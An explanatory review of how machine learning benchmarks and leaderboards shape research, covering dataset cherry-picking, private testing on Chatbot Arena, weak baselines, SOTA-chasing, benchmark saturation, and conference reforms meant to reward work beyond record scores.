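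One study tested 13 forecasting methods, from classical statistics to recent neural networks, on 13 common datasets and ranked the methods on different subsets of those datasets. With a suitable choice of four datasets, six of the 13 methods could come first, and ten could come in the top three. The recent neural networks were more sensitive to the choice of datasets than the classical methods. Using six datasets instead of three reduced the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%.

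There are 715 ways to choose four datasets from 13, so an author who tried them all would have many chances to find a set that makes their method look good. The experiment shows what selection could do, but it doesn't measure how often authors choose datasets for that purpose. Roque and colleagues use "cherry-picking" for both accidental and deliberate choices, and an author might pick four datasets because earlier papers used them or because larger experiments cost too much.

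*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), a paper on a large public collection of time series, gives a deliberately absurd example. Its "new method" discarded the first quarter of every series and measured the distance between what remained. This clearly beat the baseline on all 20 datasets in the results table, because the researchers had picked those 20 after seeing the results. On the full collection, the method performed badly. The paper points out that an outsider who sees only the 20 results has essentially no way to tell whether the datasets were chosen fairly.

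### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-known recent dispute about selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard for language models that is now called Arena. It has no fixed test set. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking players from the results of their matches. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B depends on the gap between their scores $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$:

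$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points about 51%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies privately tested several unreleased versions of a model on the site and published only the version they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released its Llama 4 models. Google had ten between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories had none. Singh and colleagues argue that this breaks an assumption behind the scores, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

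They also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, without telling the site. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the gap between the identical copies was statistical noise because their margins of error overlapped. That is correct, with margins of about 20 points either way, but it doesn't answer the complaint. A company that can publish the higher of two noisy scores gains places by luck over a company that submits only once.

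The size of the advantage is more doubtful. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing but reported inconsistent gains, about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that the result depended entirely on how much variation between versions Singh and colleagues had assumed. Its own simulation gave a gain of around 11 points from 50 versions with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good, independent versions would score about 14 points too high.

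LMArena also said that the undeserved part of the gain disappears as people vote on the model after its release. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned note that seems to come from the site's operators, adds that the simulation mixed up luck with real differences between versions. On this view, one purpose of a benchmark is to help a company find its best version.

The distinction is fair, but new votes remove only the luck. A company that picks the version Arena's voters like best out of 27 will keep that advantage, and whether this makes a better model depends on how closely the voters' tastes match other people's. Singh and colleagues have some indirect evidence that those tastes may not match very well. When they made Arena data 70% of the examples used to train a model, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena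 replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed requests and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the leaderboard. Arena now earns money from evaluation, at a rate of $100 million a year according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). The two sides also disagree about whether access was fair. Singh and colleagues say only a few favoured companies knew they could test many versions, while LMArena says its policy had been public since March 2024 and anyone could do so, subject to capacity.

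The site has since changed some of its rules. Under Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the score of a model that began as a private test stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted on it after release. A company that lists a model on the leaderboard shortly before releasing it must also confirm in writing that the released model is identical to the listed one. But companies can still test several versions and see the results in private. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score, including those of versions that a company later withdrew, and to set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time.

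### Weak baselines

A record can also be false because the older methods in the results table would have scored much higher with better tuning. Researchers who run these comparisons have far more reason to tune their own method than the older ones.

Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, found a striking case in MovieLens 10M, a benchmark for predicting how people will rate films. Researchers hold back a random tenth of the ratings and measure the root mean square error (RMSE) of the predictions $\hat{r}_i$ against the $n$ true ratings $r_i$:

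$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{r}_i - r_i)^2}$$

Papers at leading conferences reported steady progress on this benchmark over about five years. Rendle and colleagues went back to matrix factorisation, which the Netflix Prize had made famous, and set it up carefully. The table gives some of the results; lower error is better.

| Method | RMSE |
|---|---|
| Bayesian matrix factorisation, as later authors reported it | 0.8197 |
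| LLORMA, a new method in 2013 | 0.7815 |
| MRMA, the best new method, from 2017 | 0.7634 |
| Bayesian matrix factorisation, rerun with care | 0.7633 |
| The same, with data on when people watched films and who watched what | 0.7485 |

The plain version of the old method matched the best of the new ones. With refinements about ten years old, it improved on the 2017 record by 0.015, nearly as much as the new methods had gained between 2013 and 2017. The published comparisons had ranked the methods in the wrong order, though Rendle and colleagues acknowledge that the newer methods might also improve with better tuning and that some of the papers had produced useful techniques.

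The usual safeguards had not caught this, even though the data was public, the procedure was simple, and many of the papers reported standard deviations. One paper reported a standard deviation of only 0.0004 for this same baseline, although careful setup could lower the baseline's error by more than 0.05. Repeating an experiment with a badly tuned method gives a precise estimate of how well the method works with that tuning.

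In the Netflix Prize, the scores for basic matrix factorisation became reliable because so many people kept working on them. Early contestants reported errors of about 0.94 with this method, and later ones got below 0.90. A change in the scoring data accounts for only about 0.007 of that difference. The leading entry, which combined many methods, took a year to improve from 0.8712 to 0.8616. Learning to run one simple method properly therefore reduced the error more than a year of progress at the top of the leaderboard did.

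Rendle and colleagues attribute the contrast to incentives. A contestant gained from any reduction in error, so they could spend a month tuning an old method. An author who does this for a conference paper only shows that an old method works better than people thought, which reviewers don't usually consider worth publishing. A better result for the old method also makes the author's own new method look worse. Expertise matters too, and Koren had been on the team that won the prize. Someone who knows a method well may shuffle the data or stop training early without thinking to mention it, and an outsider who copies the published settings will get a worse result.

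Similar problems appear outside film ratings. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021) reviewed 107 papers that had surveyed or re-examined results in different parts of machine learning, and found much the same complaints throughout. In one comparison of search methods, a technique from 2004 outperformed every neural network developed through 2019. In metric learning, where programs learn to judge how similar two things are, most of the apparent progress came from newer papers using a better underlying network and more computing power for tuning. When researchers gave every method the same network and tuning resources, the best ones performed almost equally well.

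Some of the differences were in how systems were scored. Machine translation researchers commonly use a measure called BLEU. Unreported choices about how to prepare the text can change a system's BLEU score by as much as 1.8 points, much more than the 0.14 points that separated the top two systems on one translation leaderboard.

Liao and colleagues can't say how often claimed records are false, because they collected papers that looked for problems. Researchers who rerun an experiment and confirm the result may not write it up. The review does show that weak baselines were a recurring problem across many research areas by 2021, including some with well-established benchmarks.

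### Has the pattern persisted?

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 100 critiques of benchmarking published between 2014 and 2024, nearly 55% of them from 2023 or later. But the number of benchmarks also grew quickly in those years, so the increase in criticism doesn't necessarily mean that benchmarking practice got worse.

The recent evidence that a claimed record may not be a real improvement comes from Oh's leaderboards and the dispute over Arena. It is strongest when the lead is small or uneven, or when the model was chosen from many versions. Oh adds that the top models on FEV-Bench, a forecasting benchmark from 2025, are often too close to separate given its reported margins of error.

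Weak baselines are harder to assess, because these studies did not retune the old methods in recent record papers, as Rendle and colleagues did for film ratings. Roque and colleagues give an example from forecasting. In 2022, other researchers tested a one-layer linear model, about the simplest there is, against the large neural networks that then held the state of the art, and the linear model did better on several datasets. According to Oh, the team behind TabArena, a 2025 leaderboard for tabular data, concluded that they could see a model's full potential only by training it with many different settings and combining the results. An author who runs each baseline once with standard settings would therefore underestimate some of them.

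## What does rewarding the top score do to the choice of research problems?

Rewarding records could misdirect effort even if every claimed record were sound, with well-tuned baselines and a lead that held up on new data. A researcher choosing a year's project will tend to prefer work that can produce a record over useful work that can't, such as making a model cheaper to run or finding out why it works. The harm to the field is hard to measure, because nobody can inspect research that people decided not to do. But researchers have studied what kinds of work go unrewarded and how narrow the field's tasks and methods have become.

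### Work that earns no rank

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, borrow the idea of utility from economics, where it means the benefit a customer gets from a product. They treat both leaderboards and the people who use models as customers. They admit that this is an odd way to treat a leaderboard, which is inanimate, but it lets them compare what leaderboards reward with what users want.

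The leaderboard's utility for a model $m$ depends only on its rank:

$$U_{\text{leaderboard}}(m) = g(\text{rank of } m)$$

where $g$ never falls as the model moves up. A user's utility depends on several things at once:

$$U_{\text{user}}(m) = h(\text{accuracy},\ \text{compactness},\ \text{speed},\ \text{fairness},\ \dots)$$

where $h$ never falls if one of them improves and the rest stay the same. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky leave the exact shapes open, because users differ. Their argument needs only the contrast between the two. A user gets something from any gain in accuracy, while a gain that doesn't overtake a rival is worth nothing on the leaderboard. Halving the size of a model without changing its accuracy is also worth nothing there.

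Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give the example of a language task on which a simple method based on counting word sequences gets 78%, an older kind of neural network called an LSTM gets 81%, and the record-holder, built on Google's BERT language model, gets 92%. Many users would be happy with a small, cheap model that got 85%, but the leaderboard gives researchers little reason to build one, because any score between 81% and 92% would only earn second place. They report this pattern on the leaderboard for SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where most entries were large models that scored above 85%.

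An example with invented prices shows how far a model's rank can differ from its usefulness. Suppose a company sorts a million customer messages a month, and each correctly sorted message saves it either one cent or ten cents. The table adds the 85% model and a new record-holder that is slightly more accurate than the old one and costs three times as much to run.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Running cost ($ a month) | Net saving at 1 cent ($) | Net saving at 10 cents ($) | Rank |
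|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New record-holder | 92.1 | 6,000 | 3,210 | 86,100 | 1 |
| BERT-based model | 92 | 2,000 | 7,200 | 90,000 | 2 |
| Small model | 85 | 300 | 8,200 | 84,700 | 3 |
| LSTM | 81 | 200 | 7,900 | 80,800 | 4 |
| Word sequences | 78 | 100 | 7,700 | 77,900 | 5 |

If a correct answer is worth one cent, the small model is the best choice and the new record-holder is the worst. If it is worth ten cents, the BERT-based model is the best. The BERT-based model overtakes the small model at about 2.4 cents, so no single ranking could suit every user. The company should not choose the record-holder in either case.

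A ranking by overall accuracy can leave out fairness in the same way. A model that is right 95% of the time for nine-tenths of the people it serves and 65% of the time for the rest has an overall accuracy of 92%, so it would rank above a model that is right 91% of the time for everybody.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that researchers have incentives besides leaderboards. For example, researchers made DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, because people wanted cheaper models. It is 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT and keeps 97% of BERT's language understanding. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that researchers would do more such work if it also improved a model's rank. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much useful work is missing, and SNLI is their only example of a gap on a real leaderboard.

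### Gains that nobody explains

Readers may also learn little from a record about how to set the next one. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, complain that authors often make several changes to a method and never find out which raised the score. Researchers usually find this out with an ablation study, removing one change at a time and repeating the test. For a paper with three changes, this takes three extra runs, or six to cover every combination. If the authors skip them, the next group may copy all three changes when only one helped.

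Lipton and Steinhardt's main example comes from language modelling, where programs predict the next word in a text. A series of papers had credited their improvements to elaborate new network designs. Gábor Melis and colleagues then tuned the old and new networks equally carefully, and the plain LSTM, a design hardly modified since 1997, scored best. The published scores were real, but readers had wrongly concluded that the new designs produced the improvements. They would have learned more from a detailed account of the tuning.

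Records are only part of the reason for this. Lipton and Steinhardt point to reviewers' preference for technical novelty, which gives an author who sets a record through careful tuning a reason to credit a new design instead. They also suspect that reviewers let "strong results excuse weak arguments".

Studies that aim at understanding can be very informative without proposing a new algorithm. In one of Lipton and Steinhardt's examples, researchers read through the questions in a popular reading comprehension test based on news stories. A reader could answer 73% of the questions from a single sentence of the story, and only 2% required several sentences. The rest were ambiguous or contained errors. A high score therefore didn't prove that a program could follow a whole article.

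The best counterexample is AlexNet, which combined several techniques without ablation studies. Later work found some of them unnecessary. But the experiments were demanding for the time and the result was major, so waiting for a more careful paper might have harmed the field more than the confusion did. Lipton and Steinhardt accept this, but reply that most papers need only a few more days of experiments, and that the rise of neural networks also depended on careful studies of how to train them.

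Their paper is an opinion piece for a workshop on debates in the field. They chose its examples largely from researchers they admire, and they say their suggestion that the problems were getting worse is speculation.

### SOTA-chasing and its causes

Kenneth Church complained that reviewers had come to care more about numbers than insight. His complaint has grown into broader criticism of "SOTA-chasing", meaning papers that report record scores but add little of lasting value. Critics say such papers take attention away from better questions.

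For example, the organisers of MRQA, a 2019 reading comprehension competition, gathered 18 sets of questions and assigned six each to training, development and the final test. They said they wanted to know how well a program's skill carries over from one kind of question to another, but they presented the outcome mainly as a leaderboard. If they had divided the sets in several ways, they might have learned which kinds of question prepare a program for which others.

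TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search engines, discourages competing for the top score. Its participants sign a form that forbids them to advertise their results. In one recent part of TREC, the organisers compared types of method and found that large pretrained language models beat other neural networks, which beat traditional techniques. Other researchers can use that finding without knowing which team scored highest.

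Critics also say that SOTA-chasing gives linguists and dictionary-makers little reason to keep coming to language-processing conferences. Some reviewers have told authors that hand-built resources such as WordNet, a database of word meanings, no longer matter because the language model BERT works so well.

The critics name two root causes. One is that nobody plans for the long term any more. When DARPA ran the tests, officials chose tasks to serve long-range goals. Later, a student could pick a task from Papers with Code and try to beat its top score before the next deadline. The other cause is that conferences assign papers to reviewers badly. They now rely on software to make the assignments, and they recruit students and people from other specialties as reviewers. Authors who can't expect a knowledgeable reviewer need an argument that works on anyone, such as a record score.

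In the 1990s, a good score protected authors from experts who belonged to a rival school of thought, but according to this second explanation, it now protects them from reviewers who aren't experts.

The available figures don't support the idea that poor matching of reviewers is the main cause of SOTA-chasing very well. If it were, one would expect the share of accepted ACL abstracts that mention the state of the art to have risen after ACL moved to a more automated reviewing system for its 2022 meeting. In Oh's counts, that share fell steeply. The phrase is a crude measure of SOTA-chasing, though, and much else changed in language research over those years.

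### A few popular datasets

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, used data from Papers with Code to trace what happened to 3,765 vision and language benchmarks after their release. Only 1,935 of them (51%) had results from three or more different dates, so about half had seen little competition.

Researchers concentrate on a small share of datasets. Ott and colleagues found that, among datasets whose first results appeared in 2018, the most popular 22% in language and 21% in vision featured in as many papers as all the others combined. When they included datasets of every age, the figures were 10% and 5%.

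Koch, Denton, Hanna and Foster found in 2021 that about half of all dataset use involved datasets from 12 institutions, including Stanford, Princeton, Microsoft and Google. Ott and colleagues report that the same study found that this concentration had increased over time and that researchers often reused existing datasets for new tasks. Language researchers were an exception and made more new datasets for particular tasks.

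Researchers need to concentrate on the same datasets to some extent. A leaderboard with two entries shows very little, and ImageNet was useful largely because so many of them used it. Concentration does harm if a popular dataset poorly represents the problem researchers care about, or if they keep competing on it after they have stopped learning from it.

Ott and colleagues looked for the second problem by studying how records improve over time. To compare different benchmarks, they expressed each improvement as a share of the total gain so far:

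$$r_i = \frac{R_i - R_{i-1}}{M - A}$$

Here $R_i$ is the new record, $R_{i-1}$ is the one before it, $A$ is the first result and $M$ is the latest record. If the records on a benchmark are 50, 60, 64 and 65, the three steps make up 67%, 27% and 7% of the total gain, so progress has nearly stopped.

They then took the 1,079 record histories that had at least five records over at least a year and sorted them by shape. In 460 of them (43%), scores rose fairly steadily. In 378 (35%), scores came close to their highest level early and then barely moved. The other 241 (22%) were flat for a long time and then jumped.

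The second group also includes unsolved benchmarks. Scores can level off because models have reached the test's ceiling, because the available methods have stopped improving, or because people have lost interest, and the curve looks the same in each case. Scores can also jump after a long flat period, so a stalled benchmark isn't necessarily finished.

Lotfi and colleagues write that by mid-2026 the leading benchmarks were largely saturated, meaning the best models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to separate them. They cite a 2026 study of 60 language model benchmarks by Mubashara Akhtar and colleagues, which found that saturation had become normal. In one sense this is a success, since models can now do the tested tasks. But the remaining points on a saturated test may depend on mislabelled examples and other quirks, and a researcher who pursues them learns mostly about the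 test. The field usually responds by building a harder benchmark, which restores the contest but leaves open whether a contest is the best way to study the problem.

### What influential papers say they value

The way researchers justify their work also shows their priorities. Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited machine learning papers and recorded the values they appealed to. According to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), performance was the most common, appearing in 87% of the papers, and building on past work came second. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), which presents the same research, ranks novelty sixth and observes that researchers usually meant a new method or theorem by this. It concludes that they mainly tried to establish themselves by the research community's own standards and paid relatively little attention to how people use machine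 learning in practice.

A paper can appeal to performance without claiming a record, and most engineers would want their work to perform well. The sample also includes only successful papers, so it can't show whether papers with other priorities failed because of those priorities. The 87% does show how common it is to justify research by performance.

Research papers still express values other than performance. For *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), three researchers searched 100 computer science abstracts for statements about why something is desirable. They identified ten popular values, including performance, simplicity, understanding, usability and fairness.

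### Has the field become a monoculture?

In the most serious version of the charge, Koch and Peterson compare AI research to a farm that grows a single crop. The crop is ever-larger neural networks, which have been very productive, but other approaches with different strengths make up a shrinking share of research.

If a record establishes that a paper matters, the safest career plan is to make a small change to the current record-holding model. Someone who starts from a different kind of model must first make up for years of other people's tuning. Lotfi and colleagues add that the software, training recipes and test procedures also suit the established method, so the newcomer has to rebuild much of this to get comparable results.

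Technology companies had their own reason to favour large networks because they owned the data and the computers. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that intellectual breakthroughs are unpredictable, while adding data and computation might bring smaller improvements, but "at least you are guaranteed" them.

The choice of benchmark may also have favored neural networks. Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, point out that one method may win with a small dataset and another with a large one. The 2010 ImageNet competition used about 1.46 million images in 1,000 categories, while the better-established PASCAL VOC had 19,737 images in 20 categories. Neural networks had won four vision contests in the 16 months before AlexNet, with much less effect on the field. On this account, researchers in 2012 discovered that neural networks were better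 and also came to agree that methods should be compared where data and computing power are plentiful, which is where neural networks do best.

One reply is that concentrating on neural networks worked. Koch and Peterson themselves say that scaling, the strategy of using more data and computation, has brought AI closer to its founders' dream of general intelligence than decades of free exploration did. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, the later version of their paper, credits the monoculture with "breakneck progress". Some of the best evidence comes from outside the benchmarks that neural networks first won, where we would expect them to do poorly if ImageNet had merely overstated their abilities. AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, earned its makers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

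Lotfi and colleagues accept that the progress is real but give benchmarks less of the credit. They argue that it relied on ideas that other people had kept working on while those ideas scored badly. The LSTM drew few citations for years after 1997, as the field turned to other methods, but it later powered voice assistants. Researchers also tried neural networks for translation in 1997, but statistical systems dominated until about 2014. Attention, a mechanism central to today's language models, grew out of work on translation, and AlphaFold2 drew on that research. If every group had worked only on the leading method in 2003, there might have been much less to scale up in 2012.

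This is a good reason not to let one method take all the resources. It is weaker evidence that the field has lost anything so far, since every idea on the list survived and eventually succeeded. Lotfi and colleagues admit that they can't name an idea that was lost because of benchmarks. They compare the situation to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which ones will turn out to matter. But money and talent spent on unfashionable methods are not available for scaling, and the comparison doesn't show how much variety is worth supporting.

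Lotfi and colleagues cite some independent evidence of narrowing. A 2020 analysis by Joel Klinger and others examined 110,000 AI papers and found that the diversity of topics had stopped growing. Papers with authors from private companies tended to be less diverse and more influential than purely academic ones. But rewarding records is only one possible cause. Lotfi and colleagues list others: the structure of the industry, the cost of computing and the fact that researchers converge on methods that work.

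There is good evidence that the field narrowed, but not that narrowing slowed it down. The progress since 2012 makes a slowdown hard to believe for tasks such as recognising images or translating text, where people broadly agree on what success looks like. Lotfi and colleagues are more convincing when they warn against assuming that the same approach will work for making AI systems safe or interpretable. People still disagree about what those words mean, and decades of success on other tasks can't show that a safety score measures safety.

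### Who can afford a record?

Competing for records became much more expensive after AlexNet. Dotan and Milli reproduce an OpenAI analysis of the computation used for well-known results. Until 2012 this computation doubled about every two years, which is growth of 1.4 times a year. From then until 2018 it doubled about every three and a half months, or grew about 11 times a year. A university group with a fixed budget could keep up for a while at the earlier rate, but hardly at all at the later one.

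A well-funded laboratory can also try many designs and settings and keep the best, while a small group may have to commit to its first guess. Even if both report their results honestly, the well-funded laboratory will usually find a better model.

According to Ott and colleagues, a study of 25 popular benchmarks by Fernando Martínez-Plumed and others found that long-term collaborations between universities and companies such as Google and Facebook set most of the records. The academics share the credit, but they depend on the companies' computers to set the records.

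Emma Strubell and colleagues, whom Dotan and Milli quote, warned in 2019 that researchers with good ideas but little computing power would have to work on different problems. That could be good for the field if those problems earned as much credit, but if they earn less, the field loses some of the people most likely to try something unusual. Lotfi and colleagues cite an analysis of 65 million papers and patents, which found that small teams more often disrupted existing lines of work and large teams more often developed them.

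Large companies have lowered some barriers too. Facebook and Google gave away PyTorch and TensorFlow, software that made neural networks much easier to build, and researchers can adapt a published model for far less than it cost to train. This helps with many kinds of research, but much less with holding a record on a popular benchmark, because a company with more computing power can use the same software.

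### Ideas instead of scores

In *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) proposes treating the idea, rather than the benchmark score, as the unit of value. An idea is a claim about how or why a learning system behaves as it does, with a statement of where the claim should apply. The researcher works out a "signature", a pattern that should appear in real models if the idea is right, and designs an experiment to look for it. The experiment succeeds if it gives a clear answer, whether or not any score improves.

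A technique called mixup shows how this works with a real method. It trains a network on blends of two examples, such as two photographs laid over each other:

$$x_\lambda = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j$$

The label is blended in the same proportions. This is meant to teach the network to behave smoothly between examples. If it does, the network's output should change in roughly a straight line as $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, and the network should be less likely to memorise wrong labels. Researchers can test both predictions without beating the top benchmark score.

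Diaz-Rodriguez also describes an imaginary study of "topic inertia", the idea that a language model sticks more closely to the topic of a prompt as the prompt gets longer. The idea comes from the mathematics of a single attention layer. To test it in full-sized models, the researcher would give them prompts of 10 to 200 tokens (words or parts of words) from 200 unpublished documents. For each prompt, the researcher would turn the prompt and the model's reply into lists of numbers, $u$ and $v$, that represent their meaning, and measure

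$$\text{similarity} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

which is higher when the meanings are closer. The similarity should generally rise with the length of the prompt. As a check, the researcher would repeat the test on a simple network without attention, where it should not rise.

The study would cost very little by the field's standards. Diaz-Rodriguez expects reviewers would still ask why it stopped at 200 tokens, why it left out the newest models, and whether the finding improves a leaderboard score. If the pattern is already clear at 200 tokens, a larger experiment would mainly exclude researchers who can't pay for it.

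One objection to tailor-made experiments is that researchers can tune them, even unconsciously, until they confirm the conclusion the researchers prefer. A shared benchmark is harder to manipulate this way because someone else chose the data and the metric. Diaz-Rodriguez replies that an explicit prediction and a proper control can make a small experiment just as rigorous.

The topic inertia study leaves a lot of work for the reviewer. A longer prompt gives any competent model more information about the topic, so the similarity might rise for reasons unrelated to attention. The control, a simple network without attention, is meant to rule this out. But it would also write much worse than the large models, and might drift off topic for that reason alone. A better control would be a model of similar ability that works in another way. A reviewer needs time and knowledge to notice this, whereas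 almost anyone can compare two numbers in a table.

Even a perfect experiment would show only that an idea is true. Reviewers would still have to decide whether it is important, and they could easily fall back on their own tastes. Lotfi and colleagues face the same difficulty when they ask how anyone could tell a neglected good idea from one that people were right to ignore, and they answer, "We cannot, and do not claim to." They would instead ask for rigour, conceptual clarity or novelty, and they expect some of the work chosen this way to fail.

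## What has been tried to reward other kinds of work?

Conferences and journals have tried to reward work that sets no benchmark record by telling reviewers not to require state-of-the-art results, opening separate tracks for datasets, position papers and reproductions, and asking authors to disclose more about their results. The separate tracks have clearly led to publications, but there is much less evidence that any of these measures has changed how reviewers treat an ordinary paper with a new method and a middling score.

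### Instructions to reviewers

ICLR gives the most direct instruction, telling its 2026 reviewers not to reject a paper merely because it sets no record, since a paper can contribute new and useful knowledge "without achieving state-of-the-art results". Authors also don't have to compare their work with papers published in the two months before the deadline, or with preprints that no conference or journal has accepted. NeurIPS makes no such exception for preprints.

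In 2026, NeurIPS and ICML both say that originality "does not necessarily require introducing an entirely new method". ICML asks reviewers to judge a paper's soundness separately from its impact, and its main review form doesn't mention the state of the art. NeurIPS says that improving efficiency or fairness is as valuable as a new method, but it still asks whether a paper handles a difficult task better than earlier work did.

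ACL Rolling Review treats it as a fault in a review to dismiss a paper because it doesn't beat the state of the art. Since 2021, its guidelines have listed the reviewing shortcuts that Rogers and Augenstein criticised as faults. Since October 2024, it has also let authors report common faults in their reviews, such as "'not novel' criticism without providing references". The area chair decides whether a complaint has merit and takes it into account, so an author with a modest benchmark score has some protection against a careless reviewer.

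Advice alone didn't stop reviewers from complaining that a paper set no record. Purkayastha and colleagues found such complaints in reviews from 2022, after the guidelines had changed. In 2023, reviewing shortcuts of this kind still made up 24.3% of the problems that ACL authors reported with their reviews. Without comparable figures from before 2021, we can't tell whether the advice made them less common.

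Reviewers can also follow the instructions and still count weak benchmark results against a paper. ICLR's guide includes a sample review that recommends rejection, mainly because the paper doesn't justify its algorithm or show that the problem it addresses exists. The reviewer adds that most of the results aren't statistically significant and that an older method did better on the video game Pong. These criticisms are fair when a paper claims an improvement, so conferences can't simply tell reviewers to ignore performance.

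### Letting authors say what they contribute

For its 2026 main track, NeurIPS asked authors to choose one of five "contribution types" (NeurIPS, 2026). It expected most papers to fall under General. The alternatives were Theory, Use-Inspired, Concept & Feasibility, and Negative Results. Reviewers fill in the same form for every paper but interpret its criteria according to the paper's type.

The change helps theorists most, because NeurIPS tells reviewers not to penalise a theory paper for having no experiments and says the goal of a new algorithm in such a paper "need not be to outperform state-of-the-art applied models". Use-Inspired papers must address a need that existed outside machine learning, and reviewers should expect unfamiliar datasets. An author who works on estimating forest height, for example, can cite this guidance to a reviewer who wants results on a standard benchmark.

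Concept & Feasibility is for very original ideas that one paper can't fully test. One of NeurIPS's two examples is a 2017 paper on capsule networks, a new kind of neural network, which showed promising results on tasks based on MNIST without trying to explore everything the networks could do. But the category requires high originality and significance, and authors can't switch types after submitting. Someone with a fairly original idea and a fairly good benchmark score might sensibly choose the General type and try to raise the score.

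All of NeurIPS's examples predate the categories. They show what the organisers want, but the papers evidently didn't need the new labels to attract readers. A better test of the categories will be whether reviewers accept less famous papers of the same kinds.

### TMLR's rule

Reviewers for *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that began publishing in 2022, decide whether convincing evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. A paper doesn't have to be important or set a benchmark record to be accepted.

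This gives authors more reason to make modest claims. Suppose a method beats its rivals on three datasets out of ten. The results already support the claim that it helps on those three kinds of data, but an author who calls it the new state of the art has to defend that broader claim. If a TMLR reviewer objects, the author can narrow the claim and still publish. At a conference that accepts a quarter of its submissions, the narrower claim might make the paper look less significant than its competitors.

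TMLR still judges importance by awarding some accepted papers extra labels, which TMLR (2026) calls certifications. These include Featured, Reproducibility and Survey, and one that marks papers for presentation at a conference. Authors compete for distinction, but they can publish a correct result without it.

Conference papers remain a large part of what researchers are rewarded for. NeurIPS chose only 64 TMLR papers for its 2026 Journal Track, so a student who needs a conference paper for a job application still has good reason to aim for the main track.

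### Does a benchmark track spread credit?

Researchers who build datasets used to have trouble publishing them at conferences that expected a new algorithm. In 2021, NeurIPS set up a Datasets and Benchmarks track for this work. NeurIPS reports in *From Art to Science in AI Evaluations* that the track received 1,820 submissions in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025, when it had about one submission for every eleven in the main track. Accepted papers appear in the same proceedings as main-track papers, so researchers can claim them as full NeurIPS publications.

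The track spreads credit to people who make tests as well as those who do best on them, but it also creates more tests to compete on. In 2025, 84% of the accepted papers introduced new datasets as part of a benchmark or other evaluation, and each of these could give other authors a new record to set. An author who can't lead on an established test may find it easier to lead on a new one with few entrants.

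Many of these benchmarks probably attract little competition. Ott and colleagues found that only about half of the vision and language benchmarks they traced had results from three or more dates. The rest may still have earned their creators a publication. A benchmark track can therefore reward people for producing benchmarks whether or not anyone needs them, much as the main track rewards people for setting records.

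NeurIPS seems to have recognized part of this problem. For 2026, it renamed its Datasets and Benchmarks track Evaluations & Datasets and invited studies of how benchmarks fail, become less useful over time, or lead to different conclusions under different assumptions (NeurIPS, 2026). A submission "need not 'beat a baseline'" or introduce a new dataset. A researcher who discovers that a popular benchmark is badly flawed can now submit that finding as the main contribution, without building a replacement.

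Reviewers still have to decide which of these papers matter. After the 2025 round, 58% of the 851 authors who answered a survey agreed that new requirements for hosting and describing datasets had made reviews fairer or more thorough. Some critics complained that reviewers cared more about new methods than about practical effects. The organisers acknowledged that algorithm papers have performance metrics, while the value of a dataset depends on the research it later makes possible. They want shared standards for judging this but don't have them yet.

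### Arguments and reproductions

Position papers argue for a view, for example about what the field should study or how it should test models. ICML asks reviewers to rate how well a paper supports its position and tells them not to comment on whether they agree. Every paper must also address credible opposing views. An author can therefore earn credit for a good argument without running a benchmark.

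NeurIPS's first track for position papers, in 2025, drew nearly 700 submissions. NeurIPS (2025) fully considered 496 of them and accepted 40, about 8%, compared with 24.5% in the main track. Submissions to the two tracks may have differed in quality, but an author looking for the safest route to a publication had little reason to write a position paper.

*An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2026) examined 191 papers whose reviews were public. A language model classified each paper, and a person who labelled the papers independently agreed with it 81% of the time. About 75% of the papers proposed fixing an existing practice, such as a benchmark or an evaluation method, while only 17% called for a new direction.

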